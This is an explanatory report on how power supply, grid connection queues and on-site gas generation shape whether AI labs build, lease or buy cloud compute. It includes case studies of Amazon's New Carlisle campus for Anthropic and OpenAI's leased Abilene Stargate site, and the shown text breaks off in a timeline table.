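# Build, lease or buy cloud: how power and grid connection dates shape AI labs' compute plans

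## How data centers get power, and what a lab can own, lease or buy

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI train and run their models in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. A lab can own a data center, lease one from a developer, or buy computing as a service from a cloud company that runs the data center. Large labs often do more than one of these at once.

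The supply of electricity now strongly affects whether an AI lab owns data centers, leases them or buys cloud computing. The largest AI sites now draw about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026). A developer can put up a building in one to two years, but the grid connection can take three to seven. That connection consists of the studies, contracts and equipment that let a site draw a stated amount of power from the public grid. The lab's choice therefore also determines who has to find the power and who pays if it comes late.

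### From the power plant to the chip

A transformer at the power plant raises the voltage of the electricity to reduce losses in transmission. Doubling the voltage roughly halves the current needed to carry the same power, and because the heat lost in the wire grows with the square of the current, the loss falls to about a quarter. Transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation, a fenced yard of transformers, switches and circuit breakers. Homes connect further along, to thinner distribution wires, but a load above roughly 20 MW usually has to connect to the transmission system, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection* by the energy nonprofit RMI. A big data center therefore needs either a new substation or more equipment in an existing one.

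The substation's transformers lower the voltage to a level that cables can carry around the campus, and smaller transformers beside each building lower it again, to a few hundred volts. Switchgear (heavy switches and breakers in metal cabinets) lets operators cut off a faulty circuit without shutting down the rest. Batteries supply power during an outage until the backup generators start. In the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and small regulators beside each chip reduce the voltage to around one volt.

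Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat, which pumps, chillers and fans remove. In dense AI racks, liquid usually carries the heat away from the chips because air cannot do it fast enough. Cooling also uses electricity, so facility power (everything the site draws) is larger than IT power (the part that reaches the computers). If cooling and electrical losses take 20 MW of a site's 100 MW, 80 MW remains for computing. Companies do not always make clear which figure they are announcing.

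Energization, when a building can first draw the power its computers need, requires all the equipment that delivers that power to be in place. *Transformers in 2026*, from the trade magazine POWER, describes how a developer whose transformers will arrive in a year may still be short of switchgear, breakers or cable.

### The steps of a grid connection

Up to three organizations handle a grid connection in the United States. The local utility sells the power, a transmission owner holds the high-voltage lines, and in many regions a grid operator runs the whole system. PJM is the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and ERCOT is the operator for most of Texas. One company may fill more than one of these roles. Procedures vary widely, but most places follow the steps RMI outlines: a request, a series of studies, an agreement, construction and energization.

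The developer's request names a location, an amount of power, a voltage and a date. A request costs little compared with a data center, and developers sometimes file several for one project. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, as saying that speculation by developers has inflated the queues across the country, especially in Texas. According to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), only about 5.3 GW of large loads in Texas had energized by November 18, 2025, roughly 2% of everything in the process. This low share is not a measure of speculation, because many of the other projects had only just started. Utilities cannot easily tell which requests are speculative. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory,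 found that utilities often struggle to identify duplicate requests even where they ask customers to disclose them.

Utilities have begun to charge developers for a place in the grid connection queue. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes tariffs for large loads meant to weed out weak projects, and adds that public backlash and shifting state policies complicate this. The usual tools are proof that the developer controls the land, deposits that grow at each step, and penalties for late withdrawal. These requirements also make it more expensive for a serious developer to keep a second site in reserve.

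A feasibility study comes next and gives a rough cost and date. The system impact study, which RMI considers the most critical step, then simulates the grid with the new load, usually at the summer peak, at the winter peak and during low demand in spring. If the simulated grid violates a reliability standard, engineers design an upgrade to fix the problem. A facilities study then turns the list of upgrades into construction drawings.

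Grid connection studies are delayed mostly by changes in other projects. If a data center commits while engineers are still studying a neighboring one, they may have to redo the study with both included. ERCOT calls this a common cause of repeat studies, since many requests are for 1 GW or more and a single one can change the result. A developer can also cause a repeat by moving the connection point or asking for an earlier date. Studying projects one at a time compounds these delays, according to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) by ESIG, a nonprofit group of grid engineers. ESIG recommends studying projects in groups once requests pass a certain volume, and ERCOT (2026) has since adopted a group study called Batch Zero. However, a project in a group study has to wait for its group.

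Once the studies are done, the developer decides whether to sign an interconnection agreement and post financial security. The developer normally pays for all the equipment that links its site to the grid. Who pays for upgrades deeper in the network is more contentious. Utilities often spread the cost over all customers, but may assign it to the data center. The transmission owner generally begins construction only once it has the signed agreement, the security and a notice to proceed. If the developer spends six months negotiating, or looking for a tenant whose credit will support the security, the whole project is usually delayed by six months.

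Building lines and substations requires land, permits, crews and equipment. Kahrl and Frick name construction as the longest step in some places and the studies in others, but their one worked example points to construction. American Transmission Company, which owns lines in the upper Midwest, expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months, and any work that extends a line to take 18 to 60 months. Some utilities let the customer build the connection equipment to the utility's standards, which can help if the customer has better access to contractors.

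Even a finished connection may not deliver full power at once. The grid operator first checks meters, computer models and protective equipment, and it can find a new problem late. Data centers have tended to disconnect during brief voltage dips that other customers ride through, and losing several gigawatts at once puts the whole system at risk. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, responded in 2025 by proposing new technical standards, which could force developers to change finished designs. Texas has since changed its rules further. Operators also release power in stages. A site may get its first 200 MW from existing lines but have to wait for a particular upgrade to get the next 300 MW.

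The United States has no national procedure for connecting large loads to the grid. When Kahrl and Frick wrote, only three American grid operators had a dedicated process for them. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, told grid operators to justify or reform their rules. Its orders give guidance but set no single national tariff, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's summary, *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026).

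Non-firm or provisional service could matter more to AI labs than faster paperwork. Utilities have traditionally offered large customers only firm service, which requires enough capacity to supply them in every hour of the year. Under non-firm or provisional service, a data center connects before the upgrades are complete and agrees to cut its demand when the grid is strained. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, proposed a version in which customers would move to firm service within five years. *Power system plans to meet large-load demand miss near-term solutions* (Trabish, 2026) reports that regional planners are now concentrating on this sort of flexible access to existing lines, while some analysts would put more emphasis on technology that increases those lines' capacity. A lab that accepts non-firm service needs batteries, generators or work it can pause.

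### How long each part takes

Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) puts data center construction at 12 to 24 months and a grid connection at 36 to 84 months. I think the second range describes crowded areas, since RMI's nationwide range runs from several months to several years.

 

There is little hard evidence on how long data centers wait for power, because most utilities publish nothing about it. Widely quoted figures, such as the five-year national average that Rabobank quotes or Gillett's median of 55 months, are for power plants waiting to connect. American Transmission Company's numbers are a better check. Its studies and line construction together take 24 to 78 months, close to Rabobank's range. The worst cases are near the top of that range. In late 2025, for example, AEP Ohio, the utility for much of central Ohio, said it could not reliably serve any of 13 GW of new data center load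 until the last quarter of 2031.

Estimates of transformer lead times vary widely. POWER cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which large power transformers took 128 weeks on average, about two and a half years, and switchgear took 44 weeks. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 months for the largest. A broker who spoke to POWER denies that there is any shortage and offers delivery 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. The broker has a financial interest in selling transformers, and POWER could not confirm the claim, but buyers who accept less familiar manufacturers may well have shorter waits.

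| Item | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data center building | 12–24 months | Rabobank |
| Grid connection in crowded areas | 36–84 months | Rabobank |
| Large power transformer | About 30 months on average in 2025 | POWER |
| Switchgear | About 10 months in 2025 | POWER |
| Fuel cells | About 3 months | Rabobank |
| Gas engines and smaller turbines | 12–24 months | Rabobank |
| Large gas turbines | 36–84 months | Rabobank |
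| AI chips | No standard public figure; large buyers negotiate delivery privately | |

These times overlap, and the slowest item determines when the data center can open. If a developer starts an 18-month building and a 48-month connection on the same day, the building stands without grid power for two and a half years. Developers can start the building later, order transformers before the studies end, or generate their own power while they wait for the connection. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned data center capacity to come online. It also describes local opposition and shortages of skilled labor.

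### Too few power plants, or too few wires

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty connecting them. On this view, some power plants have output to spare, but either the lines and substations near the site cannot deliver it or nobody has finished the study that would show whether they can. In a generation shortage, by contrast, the region's plants cannot cover demand in the tightest hours, however good the wires are.

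PJM also has the second problem. Its December 2025 auction, which secures generating capacity for 2027–28, fell 6,623 MW short of the reserve target, the first time the region as a whole had missed it. According to Rabobank, the price hit a cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day, up from $28.92 two years earlier. Gillett's argument is therefore more convincing for the whole country over a year than for PJM at peak demand.

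The two shortages also make each other worse. New power plants need grid connections too, and their median wait grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Kahrl and Frick think this queue may be the main cause of data center delays in some places. Developers can miss the problem because a data center's connection studies do not generally test whether the region has enough generation. A new line will not help a site in a region with too few power plants. On-site generators can help with both shortages, as can an agreement to use less power when the grid is most strained.

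### Generating power at the site

Data centers have long kept generators for emergencies. *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* (Garbien, Pogue and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift toward using on-site generation as the main supply. Developers have announced more than 130 GW of on-site generation in the United States, over 80% of it gas, but Rabobank cites an S&P Global forecast that only 22 to 32 GW will be running by 2030.

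Fuel cells are the quickest option. They turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit little local pollution and air permits are easier to get. The 90-day figure comes from Oracle, a customer, and limited manufacturing makes it doubtful that many gigawatt sites could get fuel cells that quickly at the same time. Gas engines take one to two years. Each produces between 2.5 and 35 MW, so a large campus may need hundreds, which would require a lot of maintenance, but they can serve as backup once the grid connection arrives. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from aircraft engines, take about as long and produce 25 to 50 MW each. Abilene uses some.

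Large gas turbines use fuel more efficiently, but the factories that make them are fully booked. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had 116 GW under contract by August 2026 and was selling delivery slots for 2031. In one quarter it shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for another 20 GW. Solar and wind farms take 18 to 36 months and need a lot of land. They also need batteries and usually another power source for long periods with little sun or wind. New small nuclear reactors will supply little power before the 2030s.

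A developer can also build a data center beside an existing power plant and connect it on the plant's side of the grid connection. FERC (2026) calls this co-located load. The developer doesn't have to wait for a turbine, but grid operators still have to study what happens when the plant fails and the data center draws power from the grid instead.

A gas-powered site needs a fuel supply and an air permit as well as generating equipment. Generating 1 GW continuously burns around 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, at the fuel consumption Rabobank assumes for engines. That requires a pipeline with spare capacity, often a new branch line, and a supply contract that holds in winter, when homes also need gas. The air permit can take longer where the air is already polluted or where neighbors object. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns. Rabobank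 assumes 40% to 65% more capacity than the load, so a 1 GW campus would install 1.4 to 1.65 GW. This extra capacity is one reason on-site power usually costs more than grid power.

### Five kinds of contract

Under a cloud contract, a lab buys computing from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which supplies the site, the power and usually the chips. A neocloud contract works in much the same way, but the seller is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, Nebius or Nscale, that mainly rents out AI chips. Neoclouds often borrow heavily to buy those chips, and lenders want to see a customer who has promised to pay. This makes take-or-pay terms important, because they require the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it.

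Leasing a data center involves the lab more directly in securing power than buying cloud does. The developer provides a powered shell, which is a finished building with electricity and usually cooling but no chips. The lab can then buy chips or lease them from a finance company or supplier. If the lab owns the site, it deals with the utility itself. Most contracts of this size are confidential and their terms vary, so the entries below show only common patterns.

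| Form | Who finds the power | Who pays if it is late | Length of commitment | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | Cloud company | Cloud company carries the idle site and chips; lab loses time | Hours for small amounts, several years for large ones | At once if capacity is free; otherwise when the seller's next site has power |
| Neocloud contract | Neocloud or its landlord | Neocloud, which may owe lenders before the lab pays it; lab loses time | Usually several years, take-or-pay | Weeks or months if powered space exists; otherwise as for cloud |
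| Leased shell, leased chips | Developer | Developer loses rent; lab may already owe rent on chips | Often 10–20 years for the building, a few for the chips | When the shell has power and the chips arrive |
| Leased shell, owned chips | Developer | Developer loses rent; lab carries idle chips | Often 10–20 years for the building; chips for their useful life | When the shell has power and the chips arrive |
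| Owned site | Lab | Lab, apart from what it can recover from contractors | Decades, plus any minimum payments to the utility | One to two years if power is ready; three to seven if it must wait for a crowded grid |

In every row, the lab loses time. A seller may pay damages or let the lab cancel, but neither gives the lab a working cluster, and a lab that cancels has to look for capacity in the same tight market. Buying cloud service shifts the power problem to the seller but doesn't solve it. The seller can fill a small order from spare chips, but for a gigawatt it has to find a site and a grid connection like any other developer.

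The contract's definition of delivery also matters, because it can determine when payments start. A landlord might want rent to start when the building is complete, while a tenant might want it to start only when it can draw full power, which could be a year or more later. Similarly, a lab that leases chips could pay for them before it can use them if payments start when the chips reach the warehouse. The risk grows when a lab buys from a neocloud that leases from a developer that is waiting for a utility, because each contract may set a different delivery date and a different remedy for delay.

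Owning the site gives the lab the most options if power is late. It can add gas engines, accept non-firm service or move chips to another building, whereas a cloud customer can do little except press the seller. But owning requires a long commitment made early, sometimes before the lab knows how much computing it will need. Labs can reduce that early commitment by securing the site and its power first and ordering the chips once the delivery date is clearer. They then risk paying for a powered building with nothing in it, but that usually costs much less than a building full of chips with no power.

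## New Carlisle, Indiana: cloud capacity on grid power

Anthropic gets some of its computing from a campus near New Carlisle, in northern Indiana, through a cloud contract with Amazon. Amazon built the site, owns the chips and gets its electricity from the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power. The campus is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic. It had roughly 500 MW about 20 months after the first request on record, while developers in crowded areas now expect to wait three to seven years.

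### Building the campus

The request for power came before any construction. In October 2023, PJM's planning slides, *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2023), listed a customer's request for 1,500 MW for a data center at New Carlisle, with first service by December 15, 2026. AEP is American Electric Power, the parent company of Indiana Michigan Power. The slides don't name the customer, but later ones use the label "Project Amazing", and the amounts of power fit Amazon's campus.

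By June 2024 the request in PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2024) had fallen to 1,100 MW. That November PJM listed another 437 MW for March 2027, which brought the total back to about the original figure, so the customer may have split the project into stages. PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2025) lists a further 692 MW for June 2029. If all of these requests are Amazon's, the company has asked for 2,229 MW, very close to the 2.2 GW planned for the finished campus, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025).

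DataCenterNews reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. That timeline leaves out site preparation. Satellite images in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a record kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, show land being cleared in February 2024, two months before Amazon announced the project. Epoch counts the first seven buildings as operational by June 2025, about 16 months after clearing began.

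Amazon built many similar buildings of about 57 MW of IT power each and opened them in batches. It filled them with Trainium2, a chip of its own design, so it did not have to compete with other buyers for Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud division said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. The buildings use outside air for cooling instead of the chillers used at many AI data centers. This probably saved time, since Amazon had less equipment to order and install.

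| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Likely facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 450–520 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 720–810 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 1,040–1,180 MW | 686,000 |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 1,190–1,350 MW | 818,000 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW | 2,200–2,500 MW | 1,746,000 |

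The IT power and chip figures come from Epoch AI. The upper end of each facility power range multiplies IT power by 1.3, the typical ratio of facility to IT power given in Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The lower end uses 1.14, which is the planned 2.2 GW divided by the projected IT power. This lower ratio may suit an air-cooled site better.

Epoch's dates could be off by some months. Epoch generally assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, then adjusts for visible generators and cooling equipment.

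### Why the grid could deliver

High-voltage lines already ran close to the site. In the October 2024 plan that PJM published, AEP would build two new 345-kilovolt stations, Larrison Drive and New Prairie, and route existing lines through them. The customer's substations would connect directly to the new stations. AEP would also replace five circuit breakers at the nearby Olive station that could no longer interrupt the largest possible fault.

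The plan cost $185 million, up from an earlier $156 million. That is about half of one percent of the campus's capital cost so far, which Epoch puts at $39.3 billion. The plan also included no long new transmission line, which is often one of the slowest parts of a connection. AEP's ownership of both the utility and much of the local transmission system probably helped too.

It is still unclear how the first buildings got power so early. They were running by mid-2025, but AEP gave December 15, 2026 as the in-service date for both stations and was still defining the scope of the work in October 2024. An AEP executive later told investors that Amazon had connected a data center to AEP's Indiana system, according to Industrial Info Resources' *AEP Expands T&D Capacity, Adds NGCC Plant as Load Growth Looms*. AEP may have finished one station early or supplied the first buildings through temporary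 equipment. Larrison Drive alone would serve 550 MW, about what seven buildings need.

The utility, however, had little new generation ready. Indiana Michigan Power's *2024 Integrated Resource Plan* (2025) forecasts that peak load will more than double between 2023 and the end of 2030. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the utility expected its peak in Indiana alone to grow from 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW. Amazon's first 1,100 MW would equal about 39% of the 2,800 MW peak.

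Indiana Michigan Power listed 180 MW of solar and 100 MW of wind with 2025 start dates, and another 100 MW of solar for 2026. The larger additions were gas capacity purchases of 210 MW in 2027 and 840 MW in 2028. In a capacity purchase, the utility pays a power plant to be available when demand is highest but doesn't buy its energy. The early buildings must have run mostly on existing power plants, either the utility's own or others in the PJM region.

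Later customers may not find as much spare grid capacity. PJM's auction fell short of its reserve target in December 2025, about six months after the campus began running. ACEEE (2025), an energy efficiency nonprofit, told Indiana's regulator that very large data centers would make up 60% of the utility's peak demand in 2030, as a coal plant retires. A neighboring utility, Northern Indiana Public Service Company, took a different approach in a case before the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026). It proposed a special contract for one data center customer, under which an affiliated company would own the new generation.

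Amazon also had to commit to remaining a customer for the long term. In November 2024 the utility filed a settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer groups on terms for large customers. The terms apply to new or expanded sites of at least 70 MW, or 150 MW across one company. Initial contracts must run for at least 12 years, which can follow a ramp-up period of up to five years, Utility Dive reports. The regulator approved the deal in February 2025 and added a condition on contract reductions of more than 20%, according to Power Technology.

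The utility said the settlement would protect its other customers from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need. But the parties left cost allocation questions to later cases, so it is too early to know how fully those customers will be protected. Amazon's contract for the first 1,100 MW may also differ from these general terms, since the request was more than a year old when the parties settled.

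### What Anthropic gained and gave up

A 17-year commitment to buy electricity is risky for an AI lab. The chips in the buildings will be obsolete well before it ends, and no lab can forecast its needs that far ahead. Amazon can take the risk more easily because its other cloud customers could use the site. Anthropic got hundreds of thousands of chips without having to raise the $39.3 billion, buy land, negotiate with AEP, order transformers or apply for an air permit for the backup generators.

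It does have to pay Amazon enough to make the investment worthwhile. The price for New Carlisle is not public, but as a rough guide, $39.3 billion spread evenly over five years comes to almost $8 billion a year before electricity, staff or profit. Five years is reasonable for chips but short for buildings. A lab that could borrow as cheaply as Amazon and keep the site full might pay less as an owner, but few labs could have done either in 2024.

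Anthropic loses some control by using Amazon's cloud, because Amazon decides which buildings open first, which chips go into them and when the next phase starts. Epoch expects the next 14 buildings to use Trainium3, Amazon's newer chip. Leaving Amazon is also harder for Anthropic because software its engineers have tuned for Trainium needs more work before it runs well on Nvidia or Google chips.

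Amazon also sells its own AI models, called Nova, and could someday want the capacity for them or for another customer. But its interests partly align with Anthropic's, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and a frontier lab using Trainium at this scale is its best advertisement for the chip. Although Anthropic has wider commitments to Amazon, it has limited its dependence by also buying computing from other companies.

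### Which site reached a gigawatt first

New Carlisle was at 500 MW in June 2025 and above 1 GW in March 2026, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* concludes, "Ultimately grid power, not jet engines, delivered the first gigawatt data center." The jet engines are the aircraft-derived turbines at OpenAI's Abilene site.

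Epoch's records support Cleanview's dates if the gigawatt refers to facility power. In March 2026 the campus had 910 MW of IT power, and adding 10% for cooling and electrical losses would bring the total just above 1 GW. IT power alone reached 1 GW in October 2026. Abilene was far behind, with 206 MW of IT power in March, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

The utility's plan gives some reason for caution about Epoch's October figure, which implies at least 1,190 MW of facility power. The plan provided for 1,100 MW by December 2026 and another 437 MW by March 2027. AEP may have delivered the second block early too, or some buildings may not yet have been able to draw all the power their equipment can use. Satellite images can show that a building looks finished but not how much power it is drawing.

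Cleanview's comparison leaves out xAI, whose Colossus 2 site in Memphis is the more serious rival. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. In 2025, Epoch forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 would do so in February, a gap smaller than the likely error in either date.

Epoch AI's later estimates disagree about which site is larger. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from November, ranks New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Another Epoch AI page gives the same figure for New Carlisle but puts Colossus 2 ahead at 1,246 MW. Both sites had clearly passed 1 GW of facility power by then, but neither ranking gives the date when Colossus 2 did.

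Cleanview is therefore right that Amazon's grid-powered campus beat Abilene, but its broader claim is unproven. If Musk's date is correct, the first gigawatt site relied heavily on its own gas turbines. New Carlisle is still good evidence that a grid connection can be as fast as on-site power where high-capacity power lines run past the site and the utility can supply the first few hundred megawatts from existing plants.

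### Amazon's dispute with PacifiCorp in Oregon

Amazon has had much less success with the grid in Oregon. In October 2025 it filed a complaint with the state regulator against PacifiCorp, a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway. The complaint, Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Amazon Data Services, Inc. v. PacifiCorp, dba Pacific Power* (2025), concerns four data center campuses code-named Specialized, Litespeed, Pivot and Gray.

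PacifiCorp's process required three contracts: one to study the connection, one to finish the engineering and order equipment, and one to build the upgrades and supply power. Amazon signed the first contract for Specialized and Litespeed in June 2021 and the final ones in July 2022 and May 2023. According to Amazon, Specialized had been short of power since January 2025, and Litespeed had received none. For Pivot and Gray, Amazon had paid for studies and engineering but had no final contract. Amazon asked the regulator either to make PacifiCorp deliver or to let another utility serve the sites.

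PacifiCorp (2025) denied breaking the contracts. It said that Specialized had received all the power it needed, and that Amazon had consistently asked for far less than it was entitled to. PacifiCorp conceded that it had delivered no power to Litespeed when Amazon filed the complaint, and that the permanent connection would miss its target date. It has since supplied Litespeed with what it calls bridging power, a temporary service until the upgrades are finished.

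PacifiCorp blamed the delay partly on Amazon, which it accused of missing steps in the construction schedule, and partly on another utility, Portland General Electric, which had to upgrade one of its substations. PacifiCorp also needed land rights from an owner who negotiated for a long time. The public versions of both filings redact the megawatts and most of the dollar figures, so outsiders can't judge the size of the shortfall at Specialized. The delay at Litespeed is clear, because the campus had no power more than four years after the first contract.

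Amazon also refused to pay the 32.6% that PacifiCorp added to its construction payments to cover the income tax PacifiCorp owes on them. In summer 2025, while the two companies were negotiating a single contract for all four campuses, Oregon passed a law to stop utilities from shifting data center costs to other customers. PacifiCorp argues that the law applies to all four sites. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (November 2026) announced rules under that law for future data centers in PacifiCorp's territory.

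New Carlisle was simpler than Amazon's Oregon sites. AEP could connect the site to its own lines, whereas PacifiCorp depended on someone else's substation. In Indiana, Amazon and the utility also agreed on general terms for large customers before the first buildings opened. In Oregon, the rules changed after Amazon had signed contracts and spent heavily on the sites.

Amazon could take PacifiCorp to the regulator over their contracts, but an AI lab waiting for cloud capacity at Litespeed would have had no contract with the utility to enforce.

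## Abilene, Texas: a leased site with its own gas turbines

OpenAI trains and runs models at a campus in Abilene, Texas, but owns none of it. It buys computing from Oracle, which owns the chips. Oracle leases the buildings from the developer Crusoe, and Crusoe leases the land from the energy company Lancium. The campus was the first in Stargate, a $500 billion data center program involving OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Like Amazon's campus in Indiana, it has a grid connection, but it also has a 360 MW gas plant. The first two buildings opened quickly. The other six took longer than Crusoe had promised, and in March 2026 OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site.

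### Four companies in a chain

Lancium began work on the site well before OpenAI needed it. It had planned a bitcoin farm there and broke ground at the end of 2022, according to CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*. Lancium already had a 200 MW substation when Crusoe started building in June 2024. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, reported that a second, 1 GW substation was under construction.

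Crusoe, a former bitcoin miner, holds its part of the campus under a ground lease, meaning that it rents the land and puts its own buildings on it. Crusoe (2024) said from the start that Lancium would supply the land and the power connection, and that Crusoe would own and develop the data center.

Crusoe needed outside money to build the campus, and in October 2024 it announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund the first two buildings (Crusoe, 2024). By May 2025 the venture had grown to $15 billion and covered all eight buildings (Crusoe, 2025). A single tenant had leased the whole campus before most of it was built. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), an announcement by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, calls this tenant only a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler", meaning a very large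 cloud company, but other reports make clear that it is Oracle.

Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, which relays a Financial Times report. The same report put JPMorgan's loans at $9.6 billion and the owners' investment at around $5 billion, which together roughly match the $15 billion venture. Oracle would also buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 50,000 per building, and rent the computing power to OpenAI. At the $40 billion given in Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025), the chips would cost more than twice as much as the buildings.

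The contracts are private, so the last column of this table is partly an inference from what each company has paid for.

| Company | Role | Main commitment | Likely loss if power is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Owns the land, builds the substations, arranges the grid connection | Land and substations | Depends on the ground lease |
| Crusoe and its investors | Develop and own the buildings | About $5 billion of their own money and $9.6 billion of loans | Rent, while interest on the loans continues |
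| Oracle | Leases the buildings, owns the chips, runs the cloud service | A 15-year lease and about $40 billion of chips | Payments from OpenAI, while the chips lose value |
| OpenAI | Uses the computing | Payments to Oracle | Time, and possibly a share of extra costs |

Oracle probably has the most money at risk. Even if it owes no rent until a building is ready, it has to order the chips long before then. The first racks arrived in June 2025, about three months before the first building was fully operational. Ordinary installation work took up much of that time, but any delay in the power would have made the wait longer.

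If chips are useful for about five years, Oracle will need to replace them twice during a 15-year lease. It will also have to find another customer if OpenAI leaves.

OpenAI may share some of these costs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, citing the news site The Information, reports that Oracle and OpenAI agreed to share cost overruns and savings in a 4.5 GW deal covering several sites. It is unclear whether the agreement covers Abilene. OpenAI is three contracts away from Lancium, which arranges the grid connection, so it has little direct influence over when the power arrives.

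### A grid connection and a gas plant

Lancium planned a 1.2 GW grid connection, with batteries and solar panels at the site, according to Crusoe (2025). The older substation could supply 200 MW of this, but the rest would not be available until the larger one was finished. CommercialSearch had given 2025 as the date for 1,000 MW. Satellite images reviewed by Epoch AI showed the larger substation unfinished in September 2025, close to completion in January 2026 and apparently complete by late July.

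To supplement grid power, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant, and Texas approved the application in six days, according to Cleanview. Cleanview's newsletter dates the application to five months before the Stargate announcement, which would be August 2024, but its site profile, *Stargate Abilene*, dates it to January 2025. The earlier date seems more likely, because Crusoe began clearing land for the turbines in December 2024.

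Utilities usually prefer combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. These plants burn less fuel for the same output, but buyers faced waits of up to seven years. Crusoe instead bought smaller, aircraft-derived turbines. The Abilene plant has five of these from GE Vernova, and Titan 350 gas turbines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that construction took 13 months and ended in January 2026.

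The gas plant was finished after the first two buildings had opened. Epoch AI judged that the 200 MW substation could power both of them. Their computers alone could draw 206 MW at full load, so the five turbines in place by September 2025 may have helped. Still, the early start depended heavily on the substation, which Lancium had built for another purpose.

The turbines could have made more difference in spring 2026. Four buildings need around 600 MW of facility power, half of the campus's 1.2 GW. The older substation and the gas plant could together supply 560 MW, nearly enough for all four before the larger substation was ready. Neither Crusoe nor Oracle has published how much power came from each source, so it is uncertain whether the site ran this way.

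The companies have described the plant's purpose in different ways. Crusoe said in March 2025 that the turbines would provide backup power, and Oracle has said the same, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said during a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described the supply as a mix of grid power and on-site gas.

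Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have been the main power source at first and would become backup once the full grid connection was live. This would reconcile the statements, and it fits the size of the plant, which can power only 30% of the finished campus. If the grid failed, Oracle would have to shut down most of the computers or find power elsewhere.

Crusoe ordered more turbines than this plant needed. It bought ten from GE Vernova in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025, for a total of nearly 1 GW. Cleanview thinks most or all of them could be for the Stargate campus, since together with the Titan turbines they would produce close to 1.2 GW, but Crusoe has not said where they will go. The 24 turbines not in the first plant would produce a little over 800 MW, so many of them may be for the 900 MW plant Crusoe is building next door for Microsoft.

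On-site generation was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, gave a cost per gigawatt about twice the usual figure for a powered shell.

### Fast first buildings, slower later ones

Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction in September 2024 to Crusoe's announcement that the first two buildings were running, and it has not measured a faster project. The count leaves out site preparation, and the second building may not have been ready at the time. Epoch AI still saw trucks and construction equipment beside that building in late September 2025 and estimates that it became fully operational in December.

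The first building at Abilene took 16 months from the first land clearing. After about the same time at New Carlisle, Amazon had seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power, compared with 103 MW in Abilene's one building. Crusoe had also promised to energize its first two buildings in the first half of 2025.

| Buildings | Construction began | Planned date | Operational, by Epoch AI's estimate | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
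|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2024 | First half of 2025 | September 2025 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| 2 | June 2024 | First half of 2025 | December 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
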